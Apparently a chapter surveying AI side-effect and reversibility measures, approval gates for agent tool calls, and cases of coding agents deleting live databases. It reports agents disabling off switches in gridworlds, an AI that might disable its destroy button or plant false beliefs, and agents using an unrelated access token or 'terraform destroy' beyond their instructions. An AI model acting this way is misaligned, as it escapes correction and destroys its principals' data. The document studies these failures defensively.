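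Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals, which are extra reward functions that it doesn't actually pursue. For each one, Qᵢ(s, a) is the most the agent could earn on goal i after taking action a in state s. The penalty compares the action with the no-op:

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, no-op)|.

The agent divides this by the total it could earn on the auxiliary goals after a no-op, so that the units of those goals don't matter. It has to learn one function for each goal and doesn't need to compare every pair of states.

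The vertical bars mean that gains in ability count as well as losses. The penalty includes gains, even though people seldom mind them, because a penalty on losses alone would ignore an agent's attempts to avoid shutdown. An agent about to be switched off will soon be unable to pursue any goal, so hiding or disabling the switch raises its ability to pursue nearly all of them.

### Rewarding the ability to do future tasks

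In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues derived a similar measure from a simple account of why side effects matter: people may want the agent to do something else in the same place afterward. A broken vase rules out any later task that involves putting flowers in it. In addition to its task reward, the agent therefore receives a reward for the future tasks it could still complete. In simplified form, this is

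β · Σ F(i) · γ^(Nᵢ(s)),

where F(i) is the probability of future task i, Nᵢ(s) is the number of steps needed to complete it from state s, and β sets how much future tasks matter. Krakovna and colleagues make every state an equally likely future goal. Rewarding only the ability to return to the starting state is the special case with one future task.

Without a baseline, this reward gives the agent the incentive described earlier to keep sushi from a customer. The second version therefore replaces Nᵢ(s) with the larger of Nᵢ(s) and Nᵢ(b), so the agent gets no credit for a task that would have become impossible if it had done nothing.

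The table gives all the measures for the toolbox, with γ = 0.9 and β = 1. Attainable utility preservation uses one auxiliary goal per state, which gives a reward of 1 when the robot first reaches that state. The penalty is the average over the ten goals.

| Measure | Do nothing | Unpack the tools | Push the box into the canal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability (penalty) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Relative reachability (penalty) | 0 | 0.10 | 0.72 |
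| Attainable utility (penalty) | 0 | 0.17 | 0.73 |
| Future tasks, no baseline (reward) | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.10 |
| Future tasks, with baseline (reward) | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.09 |

Unpacking scores 0.17 on attainable utility because it breaks the seal and brings the robot a step closer to hanging up the tools, which also counts as a change. The last row falls by 0.10 and 0.72 from its starting value, exactly the penalties for relative reachability. Krakovna and colleagues prove that the two measures create the same incentives when the outcomes of actions are certain. In that case, the future-task version mainly adds a reason for using the measure and a proof that it doesn't encourage interference.

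Another approach is to learn from experience which changes are irreversible. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Grinsztajn and colleagues (2021) in which a system learns, without human labels, to estimate the probability that one observation comes before another. Whole vases come before broken ones in any recording, so breaking a vase looks irreversible. Moving a chair looks reversible because chairs are moved back and forth. The method doesn't require a list of states, but it depends on what happened in the recordings, so a change that nobody undid will look permanent even if it is easy to undo.

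### Tests in small grids

The first experiments used gridworlds, simple simulations in which an agent moves between squares. In one called Box, a box stands between the agent and its goal. The quickest route pushes the box into a corner, where the agent can't move it again. A slightly longer route pushes it aside and leaves it movable. Neither route lets the agent restore the exact starting state, because the agent ends up on the other side of the box.

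Krakovna and colleagues scored performance from 0, for wedging the box in the corner, to 1, for the best safe route. Agents with the unreachability penalty scored 0 with every baseline tested, while those with relative reachability or attainable utility scored close to 1. Unreachability had one accidental success, in the sushi restaurant. The agent there could never restore the starting state, so its penalty was always at the maximum and it had no reason to touch the food.

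The 2020 experiments added Soko-coin, in which boxes stand in the way of an agent collecting coins. Each coin disappears when collected, so the task is irreversible from the first coin onward. The table shows the average number of side effects per episode that Krakovna and colleagues reported.

| Extra reward | Box | Soko-coin, 2 boxes | Soko-coin, 3 boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 3 |
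| Ability to return to the start | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, exact | 0 | 0 | Ran out of memory |
| Future tasks, approximated by a neural network | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

Rewarding the ability to return made no difference in any of these tests. The future-task reward worked perfectly when the agent could compute it exactly, but adding a third box made exact computation impossible. An approximate version still prevented about two-thirds of the side effects in the hardest case.

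Turner and colleagues tested agents in five gridworlds, each with a different behavior to avoid: wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling an off switch, putting a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt, and blocking a pallet on its way to someone. An agent using attainable utility preservation avoided all five, while one using relative reachability disabled the switch and put the vase back.

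This comparison is weaker evidence about the two measures than it seems. The relative reachability agent failed because its penalty covered only losses and its baseline was inaction from the start. Turner and colleagues expect it would have passed all five tests if it had used their choices on those two points. Their successful agent also had a perfect model of its world and planned nine steps ahead. A version that learned without a model disabled the off switch too.

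More surprisingly, the auxiliary goals could be random. Each goal assigned arbitrary rewards to the grid's states, and five were enough to prevent the side effect in the crate test. Turner and colleagues conclude that the ability to achieve one goal tends to correlate with the ability to achieve others. That is plausible in a grid with a few dozen states, where a wedged crate makes a large share of them unreachable.

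### SafeLife

The 2019 paper *SafeLife 1.0* says that relative reachability and attainable utility preservation needed more research before anyone could use them in large, changing environments. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbors. Its levels have billions of possible states, and the agent can disrupt a pattern by walking past it.

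A year later, *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested attainable utility preservation there with a single auxiliary goal. The agent took random actions for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress its observations into one number, which became the auxiliary goal. The agent then earned reward for building gray patterns or removing red cells, while the researchers measured how much it disturbed green patterns that weren't part of its reward.

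They compared it with an agent that had no penalty and with one that lost reward for every cell that differed from the starting state.

| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Reward, relative to no penalty | Agent penalized for all changed cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | Higher | Few side effects, less reward |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | Similar | Far fewer side effects, less reward |
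| Build among more green cells | 63% | Lower | Fewer side effects, less reward |
| Build while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% | Usually earned nothing |

Attainable utility preservation reduced side effects in all four tasks, and in two of them the agent also earned more reward. But the gains varied a good deal. In a further set of runs on the first task, side effects fell only to just over half their level without it. The simple penalty protected green cells better in two of the static tasks, partly because it nearly matched the researchers' own score, which counted changes to green cells. It failed badly when the world changed by itself.

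Adding auxiliary goals had reduced side effects in the earlier gridworlds, but the results with four and eight goals in SafeLife surprised Turner and colleagues, who could not explain them. It is hard to predict how well the method will work in a new setting when nobody knows why one goal works.

### Later tests with robots and language models

Some later work applies the same ideas outside these games. In *Anticipatory Planning* (2023), a robot estimates how its current plan will affect the effort needed for later tasks. In one example, a robot that plans one task at a time puts a white block in a blue region, then has to move it again when the next task needs that space. A robot that considers future tasks puts the block somewhere else, which takes slightly more effort at first. Either robot could move the block again, so the example shows that planning ahead saves effort but doesn't test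 whether it prevents permanent harm.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt attainable utility preservation to language-model agents. Computing the best achievable score on an auxiliary goal is impractical for such agents, so a group of overseers scores each proposed action instead. An overseer can be a smaller model, a safety rule or any other method that produces a number. If a₀ is a cautious alternative such as deferring, the penalty for action a is

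Σ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|,

where qᵢ is the score from overseer i. The system also adjusts the penalty weight as it runs.

They tested it on a modified version of SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, where weaker overseers constrained a strong, deliberately misaligned agent. On MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text games that tracks unethical choices, the method substantially reduced violations while preserving reward. Both tests are much richer than a box in a corridor. But the penalty now measures how differently the overseers rate an action and the cautious alternative, rather than which options the action removes, and their ratings may draw on everything they have learned about what people want.

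Kang and colleagues measure reversibility more directly. Their system looks for a sequence of steps that would undo an agent's proposed action, scores the sequence by its least reversible step, and blocks the action if the score is below 0.8. They tested it with six language models on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. Average task reward rose in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and company. Four of the six models improved on the airline tasks, by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale up to 1, but the two strongest models did worse on those tasks. Kang and colleagues note that task reward doesn't directly measure how much harm the system prevented.

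### Do the measures avoid questions of value?

These measures are attractive partly because the designer doesn't have to list what people care about. Turner's gridworld agents avoided side effects although nobody had specified what counted as one. The claim that these measures need no knowledge of human values is worth testing, because a measure like that would be especially useful after concept failure.

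Lindner and colleagues test the idea with a chemical plant run by an AI that earns reward for production. To limit the plant's effect on the environment, the designers penalize the mass of waste it releases, compared with an idle plant. Several reactions make the same product, and their wastes range from harmless oxygen to poisons.

Suppose one reaction releases 100 kilograms of oxygen and another releases 60 kilograms of poison, with production worth 50 points either way. With a penalty weight of λ per kilogram, the AI's reward is 50 − 100λ for the first reaction and 50 − 60λ for the second. The poisonous reaction scores higher at every positive λ, so no penalty weight makes the AI choose the oxygen. Once λ exceeds about 0.83, even the poisonous reaction scores below zero and the plant shuts down.

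A defender of relative reachability could answer that mass is a bad measure. Poison kills fish and makes every state with living fish unreachable, whereas oxygen does not. That is a good answer if the AI's description of the world includes fish. If the description includes only production figures and kilograms of waste, relative reachability would give the same result as before.

The score also depends on how finely the designer divides up the states, because relative reachability gives every state equal weight. Suppose the designer of the toolbox robot also records which of 91 positions on the path the sealed box is in. There are now 91 sealed states, 8 unpacked states and one canal state, or 100 in total. With γ at 1, unpacking makes 91 of them unreachable and scores 0.91, while the canal scores 0.99. The two actions look almost equally bad again, although nothing about the tools has changed.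 Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting states differently, perhaps by learning the weights from human feedback. This would help, but the weights would be a record of what people value.

In attainable utility preservation, the score depends on which auxiliary goals are chosen. If the toolbox robot's only auxiliary goal is an unbroken seal, unpacking the box and pushing it into the canal both score 1. If its only auxiliary goal is to have the box in the canal, unpacking scores 0 and pushing the box in scores 0.1, because pushing it in brings the robot closer to that goal. Neither set of scores reflects the loss of the tools. Choosing goals at random avoids an obviously bad choice, but the goals are still about features that the designer or a neural network has picked out.

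A measure also has to deal with improvements. Lindner and colleagues imagine that the AI at the plant finds a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air. The AI should use it, but a penalty on all changes gives it a reason not to. Counting only losses would remove that reason, but the measure would then have the weakness about shutdown. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge this tradeoff. Hiding from an operator and cleaning the air can both increase what the agent is able to do, and approving only the second requires some idea of what people want.

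So the measures reduce how much a designer has to specify. A few crude goals can protect many things nobody listed, as long as harming those things also makes the goals harder to achieve. But someone still has to decide which features of the world to record and how much each matters, and after concept failure, perhaps nobody knows how to do that.

### The agent's options and people's options

The measures so far count what the agent can reach or achieve. This is often a fair substitute for what people can do, since a broken vase is broken for everyone. But an action can also restrict people without restricting the agent. Suppose a household robot fits a bolt to the garden gate, too high for the owner to reach. The robot can open the gate at any time, so it can still reach every earlier state and its penalty for fitting the bolt is zero, even though the owner can no longer go into the garden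 without asking the robot.

Conversely, a robot that hands back its key to the medicine cabinet incurs a penalty for losing options, even though the change gives its owner more control.

In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied people who share a space with somebody else's AI assistant. For example, an assistant that keeps booking the best meeting rooms for a manager makes it harder for everyone else to arrange meetings. They measured these bystanders' influence as empowerment, the amount of information that a person's actions carry about the state some steps later. If a bystander chooses at random among four corridors that lead to four different rooms, the actions carry log₂ 4 = 2 bits. This falls to 0 bits if an assistant blocks the corridors so that every choice leads to the same place.

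Suppose the assistant then carries the bystander to a random room. All four rooms are still reachable, but the bystander has no influence over which one they end up in, so their empowerment stays at 0. Yang and colleagues argue that relative reachability and attainable utility preservation would miss this kind of loss.

In their simulations, an assistant moved boxes around a grid to increase its user's empowerment while a bystander pursued other goals. The bystander lost empowerment in 27% to 96% of the randomly generated layouts, depending on the assistant's abilities and objective. More capable assistants didn't always do more damage. The simulated bystanders followed fixed rules, so they could not respond strategically to the assistant the way real people might, for example by complaining or booking earlier.

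Empowerment also has problems as a safety measure. Turner and colleagues object that it depends too much on how the designer encodes actions. Krakovna and colleagues point out that it counts options regardless of which ones they are, so the total stays the same if an agent destroys one thing and creates another that offers equally many options. A person who lost access to a library and gained access to a gym might be as empowered as before and still have good reason to object.

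### Measuring people's power directly

Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham want an AI to increase people's power to achieve a wide range of goals. The AI doesn't guess which goals anyone really has. It needs a model of how people would behave if they had a given goal, and counts how many they could achieve. In the version from Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, a person's power is

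I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ,

where C(g) is the person's discounted chance of achieving goal g, and ζ is greater than 1 to favor reliable options. They suggest setting ζ to 2. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes then has log₂ 2 = 1 bit of power. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, each between two different outcomes, has four goals with a chance of one-half each. That gives log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits.

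To combine people, they use

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI), summed over everyone,

where a larger ξ gives more protection to those with the least power. Suppose two people have 1 bit each and ξ is 1. The sum is ½ + ½ = 1, so P is 0. If the first person drops to 0 bits, that person alone contributes 1 to the sum, and P stays below 0 however powerful the second becomes. The AI therefore can't justify taking one person's last choice by giving more to one other person. With ξ at 1, however, large enough gains to two others can justify it. Ruling out any trade against gains to 1,000 others who start with 1 bit each would require a ξ of about 10.

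This objective makes the AI cautious about irreversible orders, because obeying one removes the person's chance to change course. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, a person gives the wrong answer 10% of the time and γ is 0.99. According to their formula, the person's discounted chance of getting what they want is 0.89 if the AI obeys at once, 0.96 if it asks for one confirmation, and slightly less if it asks for two, so it asks once. The objective accounts for the mistakes people also make when confirming, unlike a fixed rule to confirm everything.

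*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), the first version of the proposal, included a small experiment. A simulated person was behind a locked door, and the robot didn't know where the person wanted to go. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. The 2026 paper is purely theoretical. Heitzig and Potham call for independent attempts to find flaws in the whole approach.

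Heitzig and Potham list several questionable things an AI might do to increase measured human power. It would probably disable a button that destroys it, because pressing the button would permanently deprive people of its help. It would usually leave a pause button working, unless it thought people depended on the AI too much. It might give people false beliefs about one another if this made them cooperate better. It could also gain more power than the people it helps, for example by making discoveries that only it understands. Heitzig and Potham are unsure whether all of these behaviors are undesirable, since they occur only when they increase measured human power. For a default policy, disabling the destroy button seems clearly bad, because people may need the button if the concept of power fails too.

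The formula can also favor more options than people handle well. Suppose a person is 20 times as likely to pick the option they want as any particular other option. With 5 options, they choose correctly 83% of the time and have about 1.8 bits of power. With 19 options, they choose correctly only 53% of the time, but their power rises to its maximum of about 2.4 bits. A 47% error rate may be acceptable for choosing lunch, but not for a choice that nobody can reverse. The measure also treats all goals as interchangeable, so the problem with the library and the gym applies here too.

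### A coding assistant that stops at decisions

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) tested a much simpler form of the idea in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, using a language model that helps people write code. When the next lines of code are predictable, typing them gives the programmer little influence over the result. The assistant should therefore write those lines and stop where the programmer has a real decision to make.

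For training, another language model estimates the probability of each stretch of code that a human wrote. The assistant learns to produce the longest continuation whose total probability stays above a threshold. If the next four pieces have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, the running products are 0.95, 0.86, 0.68 and 0.27. With a threshold of 0.5, the assistant writes three pieces and leaves the fourth to the programmer.

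In a study, 18 participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78% of the time. They accepted its suggestions 31% more often and later deleted 26% fewer of the characters they had accepted. In tests with another language model in the programmer's role, the method raised the success rate on hard problems by an average of 192% over ordinary fine-tuning. The human study was small, but it is better evidence of practical value than results from a gridworld.

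Predictability is a poor measure of irreversibility, though. The command that deletes the old files at the end of a cleanup script may be the script's most predictable line, and an assistant trained in this way would write it without stopping. To preserve people's options, the assistant would also need to recognize steps that remove them, even when those steps are predictable.

### Measuring the options on the server

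To compare the measures on the server, we can take the current state, with the program running, as the baseline. Deleting the program makes every state in which it runs unreachable, so relative reachability penalizes deletion heavily if the agent's description of the server includes the program's memories. If the description lists only disk space and running services, the penalty may be tiny. Attainable utility preservation has the same weakness if all the auxiliary goals concern server maintenance, because none of them requires this program.

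Pausing the program and saving its state scores well because the agent can restart it. With γ at 1, copying the program scores equally well, even though undoing the copy means deleting what may be a person. Reachability depends only on whether a route back exists, not on what happens along the way.

Measuring people's power gives another answer, which depends on who counts as a person. No employee has opened the program for months, so deleting it would take almost no power from them. If the program itself counts as a person, deletion takes away everything it could have done. The formula for P adds up the power of everyone on a list that the designer has to write. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that deciding who counts as human is likely to become a problem when their method is used on a very large scale, but in the server example it arises with a single program.

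## Sorting a software agent's actions by whether they can be undone

An agent working on a company's servers rarely has the model of the world it would need to compute which states an action makes unreachable. It acts through tool calls, structured requests to other programs such as "delete this file" or "send this email". In 2026, several research groups tried a simpler approach, in which someone labels each kind of call in advance by how its effects could be undone. A separate program, called the gate, then pauses the agent and asks a person for approval before letting through any call whose effects are among the hardest to undo.

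### Five classes of action

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose five classes:

| Class | What recovery takes | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the call changes nothing outside the agent | Act |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a recorded earlier state | Act, then tell someone |
| R2, compensable | A known further step, at a limited cost, that leads to an acceptable state | Ask, or use a budget that someone approved earlier |
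| R3, hard to recover | Help from a person or an outside process, or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | No recovery is possible | Act only if a person explicitly authorizes it |

R1 requires exact restoration, which has three conditions. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. The agent must already be able to write that state back without a person's help. No outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. Suppose an agent mistakenly cuts a price on a public web page and a customer places an order. The third condition fails because the customer acted on the wrong price, and the order remains even if the agent restores the old one.

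A tool call with several effects is classified by the effect that is hardest to undo. The same tool can fall into different classes depending on the call. For example, a database query may only read rows, or it may delete them. Waghmare and Sufi warn against classifying queries by keyword, because a query that begins with SELECT normally only reads data but can trigger a function that changes it.

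Any call that nobody has classified gets R4. This rule is itself a default policy.

A designer can lower the class of some actions by having the agent save a copy first. Overwriting a private file becomes R1 if the system confirms the copy beforehand, and goes back to its original class if the copy fails. Saving a copy can't lower the class of a payment or a message to an outsider.

### Restoration, compensation and disclosure

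Restoration brings the earlier state back, while compensation leaves a difference that people are willing to accept. For example, if an agent cancels a plane ticket it should not have booked, the traveler gets the money back minus a fee. The difference can be trivial, as in one of Waghmare and Sufi's trials, where creating a database table with automatic numbering and then removing it left an empty bookkeeping table behind.

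Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort an agent's actions into four classes: idempotent (which here means that the action changes nothing), reversible, compensable and irreversible. They study users who change their minds while an agent is working, for example by asking for an outdoor barbecue after the agent has started planning an indoor dinner. A reversible step that conflicts with the new request is easy to undo, but a compensable one always involves some loss. After a conflicting irreversible step, no plan can fully satisfy the new request. Zhai and colleagues conclude that only better tools, such as a booking service with a cancel function, can reduce these losses.

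One experiment compared an agent that undid its work from the first conflicting step onward with one that started again from the beginning. Over 144 runs each, the two scored about the same for quality, 3.07 and 3.17 out of 5. The first agent discarded an average of 0.8 completed steps, and the second discarded 11.4. The tools were simulated, and a language model judged the quality.

The two schemes classify email differently. Zhai and colleagues count a sent email as compensable, because the sender can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi put any intended delivery of content to outsiders in R4, even if the sender can delete the stored message. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, likewise group sending an email with deleting data, because the recipients have read it. A correction is enough if the email gave the wrong time for a meeting, but not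 if it disclosed someone's diagnosis. The strict label seems better as a default, since you can't tell from the tool's name what the message contains.

Compensation is also harder to rely on after concept failure, because someone has to judge whether the final state is acceptable. Anyone can check that a restored file matches the original without knowing what the file is worth. But a company that can't tell whether a program counts as someone also doesn't know what would make up for losing it. An agent in an undefined situation should therefore rely on restoration rather than compensation.

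### Disagreement about the labels

Waghmare and Sufi labeled 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to tools. They put 333 in R0 and 115 in R4, leaving 31 in R1, 18 in R2 and 39 in R3.

Sufi then reviewed 150 of the tools and rated 148. Sufi's rating matched the original label for 75 tools, was higher for 67 and lower for 6. The ratings and labels differed most for the restorable class, R1, where Sufi agreed with only one of the 31 labels. Mistakes in this class are especially dangerous because it is the only one in which an agent may change something without asking or drawing on an approved budget.

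Some of these differences came from assumptions about who could carry out the recovery and whether outsiders might notice the change. The review also wasn't independent, because AI helped draft the original labels and proposed most of the new ratings, which Sufi approved in batches. The 51% match rate therefore doesn't measure the accuracy of either set, though it does suggest that the definitions leave a lot of room for interpretation.

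The protocol lets tool makers attach hints to their tools, such as "read-only" or "destructive". Waghmare and Sufi translated these hints into classes for the 481 tools where they could compare them with their labels, and 118 differed. For 61 of those, the difference determined whether the agent had to ask. Under the hints, the agent would not have had to ask about 20 tools that the labels stopped, but would have had to ask about 41 that the labels let through. The hints also cannot express compensation. Kovalenko and Redchych cite a census of 98,291 tools that found such hints common but too coarse to describe what a call does.

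### How often a person has to approve

To estimate the burden on people, Waghmare and Sufi examined 2,158 recorded runs of one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on office and customer-service tasks and counted the calls for which their gate would have required approval. In the 1,209 harmless runs, there were 1,904 such calls, more than one in five. Of the 770 harmless runs that originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without needing approval.

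That is about 1.6 requests per task. If a company ran 1,000 such tasks a day and each request took a person 30 seconds, answering them would take about 13 hours of work a day. People who approve that many routine requests may well stop reading them, and the gate would then protect very little.

The five classes did not reduce this burden. A much cruder rule, asking before every call that changes anything, would have produced 1,895 requests.

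The gate did better against attacks. In another 949 runs, the test designers planted malicious instructions in the material the agent read. Waghmare and Sufi could identify the harmful call in 29 of the runs where the attack succeeded. Their gate would have paused all 29 calls, while the cruder rule would have paused 18. A third rule, which paused only high-severity calls, generated 1,087 requests in the harmless runs but would have caught only 9 of the 29.

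All 11 extra catches depended on treating a web page visit as a possible leak, so they support that precaution more than they support the classes. Old recordings also can't show what would have happened after a pause. The person might have approved the harmful call, or the agent might have found another way to make it.

### Restoring the old state can erase someone's later work

Waghmare and Sufi also tested whether undoing works. In eight trials, a colleague edited a file after an agent had, and the researchers then restored the copy saved before the agent's edit. Each time, the file matched its original state exactly, but the colleague's work was lost.

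They tried two more careful methods. The first restored the copy only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit. It protected the colleague's work in all eight trials but left the agent's mistake in place. The second, a three-way merge, compared the saved copy, the agent's version and the current version. It removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's when the two edits were in different paragraphs. If both had changed the same line, it left the file for a person to sort out.

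Databases and code had the same problem. An agent created a table, and someone else added a row to it. Removing the table made the database look as it had before the agent acted, but also deleted the other person's row. In Git, which records successive versions of code, a colleague saved a version after the agent had saved one. The usual undo command removed the colleague's version from the branch and kept the agent's.

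These failures come from using the wrong baseline. A saved copy records the starting state, but people usually want the file as it would now be if the agent had never touched it. The three-way merge comes closer to that. The two baselines also grow further apart over time, because more people build on a mistake the longer it goes unnoticed, so an action that was easy to undo at first may be hard to undo a few days later.

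Recovery also depends on details that a label can't include. After closing a browser tab, the researchers could recover unsaved text from a plain text box in the versions of Chromium and Firefox they tested, but not in Safari. None of the three restored text from a more elaborate editor. The researchers chose these cases to test particular claims, so the trials show that undo procedures can fail but not how often.

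### Searching for an inverse action

POLAR, the system from Kang and colleagues described earlier, looks up undo steps in a list that a person writes in advance. For each tool, the list gives the tool that reverses it, when the reversal works, and what would be lost. An exact inverse can score up to 1, a compensation scores less, and an effect on the outside world scores 0. The system doesn't run the undo steps to check that they work.

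Kang and colleagues ran each of 50 tasks three times for every combination of model and company. The average reward of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, rose from 0.29 to 0.47 on the airline tasks, but that of the much larger gpt-oss-120B fell from 0.46 to 0.21 on the retail tasks. In retail, the system most often blocked calls to return or exchange delivered goods, which have effects outside the store's records but may be what the customer asked for.

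Another test also casts doubt on the gains. Kang and colleagues removed most of the listed reversals for one model on the airline tasks, so the system refused almost every change. Reward rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the complete system in the same set of tests. The improvement may therefore come entirely from refusing to act rather than from searching for an inverse. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet shown their method is better than a simple blocker.

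### Checking facts before acting

An agent that learns more before acting can sometimes avoid the question of whether the action can be undone. *SafeCommit* (Akewar and Ranjan, 2026) describes an agent that lists the plausible states of the world and acts only if the action is safe in all of them. Otherwise, it runs a harmless check, called a probe, or picks a safer action.

In one example, an agent remembers that a folder holds only temporary files, but somebody may since have redirected the folder's path to shared results. The agent can check who owns the folder and where the path leads, or it can move the files to a holding area instead of deleting them.

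In a simulation, an agent that relied on the single most plausible state acted unsafely in 41.2% of cases. Requiring the action to be safe in every plausible state reduced this to 2.5%, but the agent then completed only 44.7% of its tasks. With up to two probes allowed, it completed 97.4% of its tasks and acted unsafely in 2.6% of cases.

In the main simulation, the agent's list always included the true state, but a real agent's list might not. When Akewar and Ranjan left the true state out about 10% of the time, the rate of unsafe actions rose to 10.1%.

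The agent on the server could use probes to find out when the lease ends, whether other software depends on the program, and whether a saved copy is complete. But it can't use them to find out whether the program is a person, so deleting the program would never pass the test, though pausing it and saving its state might.

### Small steps that add up

A gate that checks calls one at a time can approve a series of calls that together cause harm. Suppose a server holds two copies of a report. Deleting either copy is restorable while the other exists, so both deletions are labeled restorable. If the labels don't change after the first deletion, the gate can approve the second as well, and the report is lost.

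Disclosure can happen in the same way. Neither reading a private file nor opening a web page changes anything, so both are normally R0. But an agent can put the file's contents in the page's address, which sends them to whoever runs the site. Waghmare and Sufi's gate therefore raises web requests to R4 once the agent has read data, unless someone has approved every destination. This precaution accounts for the 11 extra catches.

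Numerical scores can also understate accumulated risk. Kang and colleagues give a series of undo steps the score of its lowest-scoring step, so 50 steps that each score 0.99 get 0.99 overall. If those scores were independent probabilities of success, the chance of undoing everything would be 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%.

Likewise, Akewar and Ranjan's guarantee limits the risk of a single action. With a limit of 5%, an agent that takes 20 actions could have a 64% chance of at least one unsafe action, assuming the errors are independent. They suggest dividing a total risk budget among the actions, so a total of 5% would allow each of the 20 a risk of 0.25%.

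### Two deleted databases

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Crane, describes the events. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, a separate setup for testing. When it hit a problem with its login credentials, it decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token in an unrelated file and sent the deletion command to Railway, the hosting company. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging.

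The backups seemed to be gone too. Crane restored a three-month-old copy and spent a day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that Railway later recovered all the data. The company keeps disaster backups at another site, which probably made the recovery possible.

When a person deleted a volume through Railway's website, they had 48 hours to undo the deletion. The agent used Railway's API instead, which deleted the volume immediately and apparently irreversibly. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API, the kind of change to a tool that Zhai and colleagues recommend.

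A label on a "delete volume" tool might not have prevented this deletion, because the agent sent a raw command instead of using a dedicated tool. The gate would also have had to inspect raw commands and treat any it didn't recognize as R4.

*How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*, by Alexey Grigorev (alexeyondata), describes a case from February 2026 that developed more gradually. Grigorev, who runs the online course platform DataTalks.Club, was using the agent Claude Code with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud systems based on a file listing what already exists. That file was still on an old computer, so Terraform had no record of the existing systems and began creating duplicates.

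Grigorev told the agent to delete only the duplicates, then copied the old file over. The agent unpacked the file, which replaced the current list with one that described the live platform. The agent then decided that Terraform's "destroy" command would be a cleaner way to finish. The command deleted the database, which held two and a half years of student work, and its automatic backups.

Replacing the list would have been easy to undo, but it changed what the next command would destroy. Amazon's support staff found a backup that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. Grigorev now keeps separate backups, tests daily that one of them can be restored, and runs any destructive command by hand.

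Both companies recovered their data because the hosting provider still had a copy that the agent couldn't reach. That was partly luck, since neither company knew beforehand that the copy would be available. Under Waghmare and Sufi's definitions, both deletions were still R3 at best, because recovery depended on another company's staff.

### Mistaking real systems for test systems

In July 2026, another agent mistook a live database for a test one, and backups saved only part of the data (Antipov, 2026, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*). The cybersecurity incidents that Anthropic assessed in September 2026 had a similar cause. Models mistook real systems for simulated ones and so misjudged the lasting effects of their actions.

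An agent that believes it is in a test has no reason to be careful about permanent effects, because it expects somebody to reset the system afterward. If the agent chose its own labels, it might put every call in R0. The gate should therefore use facts that don't depend on the agent's beliefs, such as which database the address belongs to. If those facts don't show whether the system is real, the gate should treat it as real, because an unnecessary request for approval is less harmful than the data loss that could follow from treating a company's real system as a test.

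### What the gate would do on the server

On the server, deleting the program without a saved copy is R4. Renewing the lease is R2 at best, because it spends money. Waghmare and Sufi put changes to a service's availability in R3, so pausing the program is R3, though it may look like R1. The gate would refer all three actions to the overseer and wait 10 hours for an answer.

Letting the lease lapse isn't a tool call, so it has no label and doesn't trigger the approval gate. It is the only option that needs no approval, even though it erases the program.

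A designer can partly fix this by approving some actions in advance. A $200 budget for extending deadlines would cover the $160 renewal, and the designer could let the agent pause any program after confirming that a complete copy is saved. The system should also label the outcome of waiting. Here it would label the end of the lease R4, the same as a command to erase the disk, and contact someone who can answer within six hours.

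## Deciding how much caution to pay for

A $200 budget for extending deadlines sets a limit on spending for caution, and the designer could just as easily have picked $20 or $20,000. Since the 1970s, economists have studied the similar question of how much a society should give up to avoid a permanent change whose value it cannot yet judge. AI researchers face this question when they set the penalty weight λ.

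### Option value

The economic argument for waiting goes back to two works from 1974, Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and Henry's *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*. Arrow and Fisher's example, as Sunstein (2008) describes it in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, is a redwood forest that the authorities can either preserve or open to clear-cutting. They don't yet know how much people will value the forest in the future. If they wait, they can still log it after learning more, but they can't undo the logging once it's done. Arrow and Fisher concluded that the authorities should count the loss of this option as a cost of logging.

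An invented case shows how large that cost can be. Suppose a town can drain a wetland to build houses and could never restore it. There is a 60% chance that the town gains $10 million overall, and a 40% chance that it loses $12 million because the wetland was preventing floods. Waiting a year costs $1 million. In millions of dollars, the town's prospects are:

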